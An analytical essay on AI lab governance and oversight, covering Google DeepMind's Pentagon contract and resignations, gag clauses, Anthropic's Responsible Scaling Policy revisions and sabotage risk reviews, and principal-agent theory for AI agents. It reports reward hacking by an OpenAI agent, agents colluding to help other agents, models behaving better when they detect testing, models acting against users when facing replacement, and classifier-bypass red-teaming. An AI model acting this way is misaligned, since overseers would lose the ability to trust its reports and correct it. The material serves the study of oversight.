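Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, accepts that a board may fail under pressure. But he argues that individuals with a say in the company's decisions face the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives, because they own shares, have friends among their colleagues and have built their self-image around the company. Turner also points out that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after failing to get a more independent structure.

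OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 gives each of them some support. The board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but had to take him back after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Hassabis could cite this as a case of a governance board failing when it was tested. Turner could answer that loyal employees made it fail. But Altman's supporters may simply have thought the board was wrong, and we can't tell from the signatures whether people signed because of shares, friendship or judgement. Transformer noted that Leike, Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded employees did not appear to have signed, which suggests that working closely with developers had not captured everyone.

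Kokotajlo later said he had given up his OpenAI equity so that he could criticise the company. His shares had given him something to lose by speaking out, even without the favours that Tirole described.

Critics of insiders also worry that their presence helps the company's reputation. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that people who stay after their company crosses such a line teach others that safety advocates will not act, which makes their next promise less credible. A respected safety researcher can have the same effect without signing anything, since her employer can mention her to a worried regulator even if no one follows her advice.

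Leaving has drawbacks too. A company that loses its most worried staff still builds the model, but with fewer people who would notice a problem. Outsiders also usually can't see what insiders have prevented. In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It publicly cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

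### Assurances about a military contract

Turner's view of trust comes largely from his attempt to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to those Google eventually signed.

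Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign such a deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected them to sign, citing Google's government business, its legal exposure and its decision in February 2025 to drop the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The memo did not persuade the managers. In late April the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night, and he left in June.

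He had also designed an alternative. His 25-page proposal would have required human control over the use of force and prevented AI from turning bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior employees would have advised on contracts, with two seats going to Google's cloud division, which sells to the government. The body could not have delayed a deal by more than ten days.

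The company could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to all its AI employees would have disclosed this. To dissolve the body, the company would have had to give notice and reveal any unresolved findings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also advisory, but employees there have to ask for a summary of its reasoning. Under Turner's version, employees would have found out without asking, which would have made it harder for executives to ignore advice while leaving the decision with them.

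The design still relied on one person, the chief scientist, who would have appointed the members. Dean, who held that post, left Google in August to start a company, a few months after Turner approached him. Turner expected the Pentagon to reject his terms anyway. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and Turner says they never answered him.

His account is detailed but one-sided. He avoids quoting private conversations and tells readers to discount what they cannot verify. He also infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. That doesn't follow, since Google could have been willing to lose Dean, or the Pentagon could have refused such limits. The managers who reassured him may have believed what they said. That would be just as troubling, because it would mean that honest people close to the decision could not predict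 it.

The American government's pressure also makes this a harder test than most disputes between developers and safety staff. Nobody had assigned Turner to review the contract, and only a few executives could decide whether to sign. A safety employee can check the logs to see whether a developer ran a test, but Turner had nothing comparable to check until the contract existed. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve.

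Anthropic's refusal complicates that conclusion. Turner says that ethics won there, which could mean that its leaders were more willing to accept the consequences. A reader replying to *Why I left Google DeepMind* instead credits Anthropic's legal structure, which gives independent trustees a role in its governance. One refusal isn't enough to show how much was due to the leaders and how much to the legal structure.

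Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection in the title of his July 2026 essay about the military contract, *Trust is not Governance*. He had called the contract's protective clauses ineffective in May, as Thomas Kirchner reported in *Ich hoffe, dass unsere Demokratien rechtzeitig aufwachen*. He resigned in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* quotes him as telling the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for safe use of AI in military and classified settings.

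Kirsch's main complaint was that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI and little ability to see it (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*). Goodwill between safety staff and developers cannot fix that, because neither group would know how the customer was using the model. Under the contract, the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner regards that wording as non-binding. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use policies.

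### Asking for permission to speak

Kirsch and Turner could publish their criticisms, but many of their former colleagues in London feared that their own contracts forbade them to do the same. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. The same day, Kirsch posted the clause from his own 2024 agreement. Current employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording.

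By early November, dozens of them had joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which drew on a *Washington Post* report. They wanted Google to free them from the clause so that they could warn the public about AI risks. One said that "the public wants to know and deserves to know," according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

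A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that the clause in new contracts no longer applied after employment ended. Existing contracts did not change, so current staff had only another assurance.

British law already cancels part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show a specified kind of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime or a threat to health and safety. That might cover a researcher who knows that a model could help someone make a weapon. It is less likely to cover one who merely thinks her employer's tests are poor or its safety team has too little computing power, which was Leike's complaint.

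An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet. Suppose a former researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that Google will sue her and that defending herself would cost £200,000. Speaking out then has an expected cost of £10,000, and she gains nothing personally. Google's assurance lowers that chance, but a later executive could withdraw the assurance. One employee told the *Post* that if the company could not enforce the clause, its purpose was basically to intimidate people.

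Google says that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels. Kirsch says that he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Google made both announcements within two weeks of his and Liguori's public statements. Publicity, rather than the internal complaint, seems to have prompted Google to act. However, the spokesperson said only that the new terms dated from "recently", so Google may have changed them before Kirsch or Liguori spoke publicly.

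## Anthropic's safety policy: from fixed rules to reports and internal review

Anthropic had already given its staff, in writing, much of what Google's researchers were asking for. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), bars the company from using non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also specifies who assesses the company's models, who decides what happens next and how staff can report a breach.

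Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the early ones it promised to hold back a model until the right safeguards were ready. Since February 2026 it has mainly promised to publish its assessment of the risks and its reasons for going ahead.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. From October 2024, Anthropic implemented this by pairing capability thresholds with required safeguards. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might have, such as helping a person with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Safety staff tested each model and had to make a case that it was well short of every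 threshold. If they couldn't, the company needed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which includes stricter security and software called "classifiers" that blocks exchanges about biological and chemical weapons.

On paper this gave safety staff considerable power. They couldn't order the company to stop, but a result they reported could oblige it to. However, the final decision rested with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. In version 3.4 the same officer approves development and release decisions, interprets the policy, and receives reports of violations.

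The rules also relied on trust to address some risks. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, so the standard no longer covered theft of a model by the company's most skilled employees. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that those few did not significantly affect the risk.

### Four breaches

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had not followed the letter of its policy. According to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), staff finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. They also replaced some placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several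 attempts. Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required between current models and more dangerous ones.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in all four cases. The missing techniques are the most worrying, because they can lower a model's score, just as too few attempts at a test can. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely and began to track such gaps.

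In the other three cases, Anthropic changed the rule: it extended the interval between tests to six months, clarified the ambiguous wording, and dropped the sixfold buffer, which nobody knew how to measure with confidence. These changes may all have been improvements, but a company that writes its own rules can always decide, after breaking one, that the rule was at fault. Outsiders had only Anthropic's description of what had happened.

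### Reporting non-compliance

Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices include at least one executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, the choices must also include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, document what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation.

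The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Otherwise, executives could keep a complaint from the board by declaring it unfounded. If a substantiated breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. The company decides whether to tell the public.

In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. A developer who wonders whether running half a set of tests is enough for a release could now ask without accusing themselves or anyone else. This is the part of the system closest to a trust-based relationship, and employees might use it to raise worries they would be reluctant to raise in a formal complaint. The update log contains no figures for inquiries or complaints, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone uses either route.

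### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Assess the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
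| Duty to delay | Applied whatever competitors did | Applies only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Main safety targets | Safeguards for each capability threshold | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Main account of risk | Capability and Safeguards Reports, from October 2024 | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Both remaining duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither duty therefore applies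 if even one competitor has a highly capable model and cannot make that argument. Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress openly. The company will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. All full-time employees can read the Roadmap, so a safety employee who needs a developer's help can point to a goal that both know the company has announced.

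Some goals are easier to judge than others. One of Anthropic's goals was to launch several ambitious security research projects, which required only that the projects begin. By April 2026 the company had marked it as achieved, and it then replaced it with more detailed goals. Another goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method for getting past the weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to try. In October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, Anthropic declared this goal met after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results. The comparison is a real test, though Anthropic ran and graded it.

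In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on each danger, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also report where its practices have departed from those it described last time. The report covers all publicly released models and some that only employees use, but it doesn't accompany each release. If Anthropic skips a test for an update, the next Risk Report could be months away. It must provide an analysis sooner only for models that are significantly more capable or, in internal use, significantly riskier.

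Version 3 also includes a plan for monitoring that goes well beyond checking whether a test ran. Anthropic wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by employees. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment suggests that developers might accept this more easily because it would apply to everyone, but a search for disloyal employees could still feel like an accusation.

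### Reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. GovAI, a research institute, gave the new version qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* because it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

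Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different main reason. He thinks the old policy had design faults that affected safety work every day. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of this kind of policy in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is defending his own project, so he isn't neutral. But he describes failures that a company would not normally publicize.

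Karnofsky thinks the fixed rules worked when the goal was ambitious but achievable. To make the classifiers hard to bypass, researchers had to build them, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, but the Responsible Scaling Officer could coordinate them because the policy made the goal official. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same protection otherwise.

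The results for computer security were mixed. Staff put much of their effort into a few measures that seemed important for ASL-3, especially limits on how quickly data could leave the company's network. Karnofsky worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Holmström and Milgrom would expect such neglect when a company rewards progress on one visible task and not on the others.

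The next safety levels caused the most trouble. Karnofsky saw no way to protect models from the best-resourced governments within about two years except by stopping or greatly slowing development. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed the threshold would in effect be asking the company to stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

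Tirole's model explains why that pressure is dangerous. The overseer in the earlier example needed a reward of at least 5 to report a developer who stood to lose 10. If her finding would halt training and the developers stood to lose 1,000, she would need a reward of at least 500. No company offers its safety staff rewards that large. A rule with very severe consequences may therefore produce less honest findings than a milder one.

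### Box-ticking or broken promises

Karnofsky also argues that people who find a rule unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. The three-month testing deadline is the best evidence for this. Anthropic found that the deadline led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and that the round that finished three days late was better for the delay. But the company responded by doubling the interval and keeping a deadline. The case shows that this rule was badly chosen, but gives little evidence on whether a company should have fixed rules at all.

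In a much larger lapse, the weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors talked to Anthropic's models and rated their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody saw any warnings.

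After discovering the gap, Anthropic ran the old exchanges through one of its models, which flagged 1,197 of them. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, most came from the company's own staff or from deliberate safety tests. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to low but not negligible, and thought it more likely that there were other similar problems.

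The fixed rules were in force for most of those eleven months, and they failed because nobody checked that the safeguard was on everywhere. The public learned of the lapse from a Risk Report, which is a point in favour of version 3. Karnofsky predicted that being honest in these reports would be easier once admitting a problem no longer led to an automatic penalty. However, Anthropic had also disclosed smaller breaches under the old policy, so it might have disclosed this one under that policy too.

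Critics mainly complain that Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and that people had relied on those promises in important decisions. Another critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in advance. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed for changes and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

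Critics also doubt that anyone can enforce the new version. In a second article on the policy, Mowshowitz called flexibility its fundamental design principle. An outside firm will check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound, so a Risk Report published on time would pass even if its conclusion was wrong.

The law may not help much either. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic covers its legal duties in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the compliance framework as weaker than that policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic may face no legal penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in the policy. Dario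 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing decisions in which the company had given something up, such as delaying its Mythos model.

Karnofsky thinks the incentives come from inside the company, where staff who miss a Roadmap goal can expect embarrassment, annoyed leaders and a worse performance review. He accepts that this is weaker than the threat of having to stop training, but thinks people respond better to a goal they can reach. These incentives depend on leaders who care about the goal. He concedes that nothing in a similar policy would stop a company whose leaders don't care from writing a vague Roadmap and an uninformative Risk Report.

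Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that policies of this kind would yield to commercial pressure. Anthropic dropped its pledge before ever having to pause, when its leaders thought the company might well cross the next thresholds within two years. That fits the prediction, but it also fits Karnofsky's account, because someone who thought the pledge was a mistake would want to remove it before it took effect. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, so rewriting the policy took a year. Anthropic made four smaller revisions in the next five months.

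OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is some evidence that a fixed threshold can still constrain a company. But the pause was short and followed a major security incident, so it does little to refute Karnofsky, who doubts that such a policy will slow any leading company significantly.

### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

With fewer fixed rules, the policy depends more on whether Anthropic's own account of the risk is right. Part of the job of its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team is to look for weaknesses in that account. The team's best-documented work is a review published in October 2025.

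Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced the exercise in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It was practice for a future requirement under the old policy that Anthropic show it had dealt with the risk of a more capable model acting against its makers' intentions. The pilot assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions, for instance by sabotaging safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Four people, including Karnofsky, wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it for the Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it externally.

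In the full report, Anthropic (2025) put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". Its main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In one test, the model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When it reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic was not very confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in such tests.

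The Stress-Testing team saw the text that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report, as well as further evidence. Anthropic also asked the team to comment on the redactions. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman describes the reviewers as an independent team that checked the report's facts, repeated much of the analysis and in effect wrote a critique.

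The reviewers accepted the risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence and disagreed with some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers and thought more time might have settled some of the differences. They published the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus. This is a good way to handle disagreement, because readers can see the objections and the authors can't quietly remove them.

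METR also received an unredacted draft of the internal review (METR, 2025). This is a valuable protection because an outsider who has read the draft could notice if the final text left out a serious objection.

But Anthropic had already released Opus 4, so the reviewers could not have stopped its release. More than nine weeks passed between the report's main draft in August and its final version in late October, and by then Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report did not cover. The edits that followed the reviews clarified the text but added no new safeguards. Bowman and colleagues say that, over a longer period, the exercise led them to revise their account of the dangers and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models to reason.

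### Reviews in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published another sabotage report, although its policy did not yet require one. Anthropic again gave the Stress-Testing team the redacted passages, and METR received a draft of the team's review (METR, 2026).

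METR broadly agreed with Anthropic but questioned whether Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In a later report on another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before, and said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep the risk low.

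Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by an AI system. Before publication, the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code and had it review the section on misaligned AI, which took 24 minutes. Clubic reports that the model judged the section honest and found no claim it thought was knowingly false, but considered one passage more reassuring than the facts allowed. The section did not mention that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed.

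An AI reviewer needs no favours from developers and can read far more than a person in the same time. However, Mythos 5 was one of the main models assessed in the section. If it had been misaligned, its review would have been worth very little. The specific omission it found is therefore more useful than its general approval, because people could verify the omission.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its definition of the main threshold for automated research only a week before 15 July. It said it wanted to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, and nothing published suggests that it made the change to avoid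 crossing the threshold. Still, removing the pledge to pause has not ended disputes about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In all these cases the reviewers accepted the conclusion and criticised the reasoning. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, but colleagues may also find it easier to question an argument than to reject its conclusion. METR's agreement is reassuring, though it relied partly on material that Anthropic supplied. The internal team will be easier to judge once it has reviewed a model that outsiders consider dangerous.

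### Who can overrule the reviewers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, internal experts draft each Risk Report and the company collects "comprehensive internal feedback" on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy does not name the Stress-Testing team or specify who must provide the feedback, so the executives could meet the requirement by getting feedback from people outside that team.

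They must send the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's body of independent trustees. They usually do this after approving the report. The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

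At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and any of them could object if the public version left out something important. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary security clearance were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material is very sensitive and the company is growing, but fewer people can now compare the two versions.

The policy does not specify who appoints the internal reviewers, assesses their performance, or sets their pay. Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and they should not depend on the company for all their income. Internal reviewers depend on it for their salaries. Anthropic could still protect them in other ways, such as letting the Trust approve the team leader's appointment and dismissal or paying the team in cash instead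 of shares, but the policy includes neither measure. The company has since filed to sell its shares to the public, which could give any reviewers who hold shares a stronger reason to avoid bad news.

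## When the AI system itself acts as an agent

AI agents now do much of the work that safety staff have to check. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second. Neither figure measures how carefully people checked the results.

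An AI agent that writes code, runs experiments and reviews other work is both a product and part of the company's workforce. Safety staff have to assess it before release and check its daily work. The two jobs affect each other, because an AI agent may help build the tests that the company will use on its next model.

### A longer chain of delegation

Suppose the developer with the Friday release asks an AI agent to run the required tests. The agent divides the tests among several other AI agents, collects their results and reports that the model passed. In economists' terms, the developer is now the first AI agent's principal, and that agent is the principal of the others. His safety colleague has to find out whether he asked for the right tests and whether the AI agents ran them. She doesn't have time to read all their logs, so she uses another AI system to search them and flag anything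 that looks wrong.

Trust between the developer and his colleague helps less when AI agents do the work. If the agents run half the tests but report a full set, the developer can pass on a false report in good faith because he doesn't know that anything is missing. His goodwill still helps if he notices something odd and mentions it, but somebody also has to check the agents' work.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that principal-agent theory, from economics, suits systems in which one AI agent delegates to others. It gives three reasons why the supervising agent knows less than the agents it delegates to. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text, and the others don't know what it has read unless it tells them. It is hard to work out from a model's internal parameters why it acts as it does. And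 an agent's explanation of a decision may differ from the reasoning that led to it, which the supervisor usually can't see.

Human reviewers have a similar difficulty. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI examined this difficulty using accident-prevention methods from aviation and nuclear power. An AI agent that submits code for review usually attaches its own account of what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to accept that account. Over several months, code and tests written by AI agents also accumulate and become people's standard for what is normal. If the agents consistently overlook a certain kind of fault, the tests may miss it too.

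The researchers worked from public descriptions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they identified ways review could fail but did not show how often it does.

### Which assumptions of agency theory still hold

Rauba and colleagues illustrate the usual economic solution with a gold mine whose owner can't see whether an employee is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three, and any other find is worth $500. Without a bonus, the employee slacks and the owner makes $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's average profit to about $1,433.

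The bonus works because the owner knows the employee likes money and dislikes effort. Nobody knows an AI agent's preferences in the same way. Developers train a model by rewarding certain results, which may give it tendencies they did not intend. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models acted against their users' interests after learning they were about to be replaced. Simulations show that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary work.

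Most economic models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The mine owner knows that the employee can work or slack. One of the main worries about capable AI agents is that they will complete a task in a harmful way that nobody had considered. An economist could add such an action to a model, but the harm would then follow from the assumption, and the model would not help estimate how likely it was.

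**Pay and penalties.** An AI agent receives no wage and loses no income if the company stops using it. The closest equivalent is the reward in training, which changes how the model behaves in future rather than giving it something to weigh against the effort of a task. A company therefore can't announce a penalty and expect an AI agent to respond as the developer does in the inspection game. The company can train a model not to skip tests, but if the training rewards results that only look right, the model may learn to produce those instead.

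This has happened at OpenAI. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task in which an AI agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received the full reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that led to the models in the incident.

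Developers expect to work with the same people next year, so they care about their reputations. An AI agent may stop running when its task ends, and the company may replace the underlying model within months. This weakens the form of trust that Perret and colleagues simulated, in which one player checks less often after the other has behaved well for a while. An AI agent's good record is much weaker evidence about the model that replaces it than a developer's honest releases are about that developer. Help Net Security notes that monitoring software may also keep applying rules written for the old model to the new one until someone updates them.

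An AI agent could be a more honest overseer than a person because it has no career, so developers have few favours to offer it. However, AI agents may help each other without getting anything back. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that during the Hugging Face incident, some AI agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. In Tirole's model, the supervisor colludes only when she gains by it, so a larger reward for honesty can stop her, but it is unclear what reward would have stopped these AI agents.

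Economists normally treat the overseer and the agent as two people with separate interests and different weaknesses, but an AI company may use one copy of a model to check another. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults will let only 4% past them both if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss exactly the same faults. Real copies probably fall between these extremes, since they can receive different instructions and evidence.

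Competition between agents may also protect the principal less than usual. An employer who can choose between many workers doesn't have to accept a bad deal from any of them. A company can run thousands of AI agents, but they may not compete if they are copies of a model that its makers trained to cooperate. AI companies could also soon be less capable than their agents in some fields, and economists have written very little about principals in that position.

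Some of the theory still applies, because AI agents have information that their overseers lack, and checking them takes resources. They are easier to oversee than people in a few ways, because a company can record everything they do and run the same agent through the same situation a thousand times. Nothing suggests that they put in less voluntary effort because checks offend them, as some of Falk and Kosfeld's participants did, though they may behave better when they can tell that somebody is testing them. Rauba and colleagues therefore make a stronger case for using economics to find where information gets lost than for using it to design rewards.

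### A model in which the AI agent can ask

An AI agent that recognised its own doubtful decisions and referred them to a person would need much less checking. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, worked out when an agent would have reason to do so. At each step in their model, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers to a human ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses to let it proceed ("trust") or to check ("oversee"). She can change the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she oversees. Otherwise the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

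In the simplest version, the human and the AI agent receive the same payoff. In one experiment, each lost 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 points whenever the agent asked and 0.1 points whenever the human checked. Suppose a proposed action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and asking and checking together always prevent the harm. The average payoff to each is then as follows.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
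|---|---|---|
| AI agent acts alone | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| AI agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

With these values, if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%, the AI agent and the human both do best when the agent asks and the human checks. Below 0.4%, both do better without the asking and checking.

In the table, the human and the AI agent can also get stuck at −5, even though they have identical interests and both would prefer −0.2. If the human always trusts, the AI agent loses 0.1 by asking, because nobody answers. If the AI agent never asks, the human loses 0.1 by checking, because she can't change anything. A company could avoid this by requiring staff to answer every request from an AI agent, at least until the agent has learned which requests are worth making.

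Overman and Bayati's main result also covers cases in which the human's and the AI agent's payoffs differ. It requires a common score, Φ, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes behaviour. The human's payoff is then Φ plus an amount, U, that depends only on what the AI agent does. If the AI agent stops asking at some step and gains 3, Φ rises by 3, and the human's payoff changes by 3 plus any change in U.

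The second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that U must not fall when the AI agent stops asking. If the time spent on each question lowers the human's payoff by 1, U rises by 1 when the agent stops asking, and she gains 4 in total. When both conditions hold, the human doesn't lose in any case where the agent benefits from acting alone. The agent can then decide when to ask, and its interests will not lead it to leave her out when she needs to be involved.

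But suppose she learned something from each question that was worth 5 to her but not counted in the common score. If the AI agent stopped asking, it would still gain 3, but she would lose 2. The ask-burden assumption rules this case out, although it seems quite likely in a safety team. Overseers can learn from an AI agent's questions where it is struggling and which instructions were unclear, much as they do from concerns that developers volunteer.

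The guarantee also weakens when the AI agent's goals differ from the human's. If each player's reward at each step can differ from a shared reward by up to κ, the human may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI agent stops asking. Here γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, the possible loss is 40, which is nearly as bad as an unsafe action in the experiment. This is an upper limit, and the actual loss could be far smaller, but minor differences in goals can add up over a long task.

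Overman and Bayati first tested the idea in a simple grid, adding hazards after an AI agent had learned a route. The simulated human could recognise danger but knew so little about the task that it replaced unsafe moves with random safe ones. The agent and the simulated human still learned to avoid every hazard, and they ended up asking and checking about 28% of the time.

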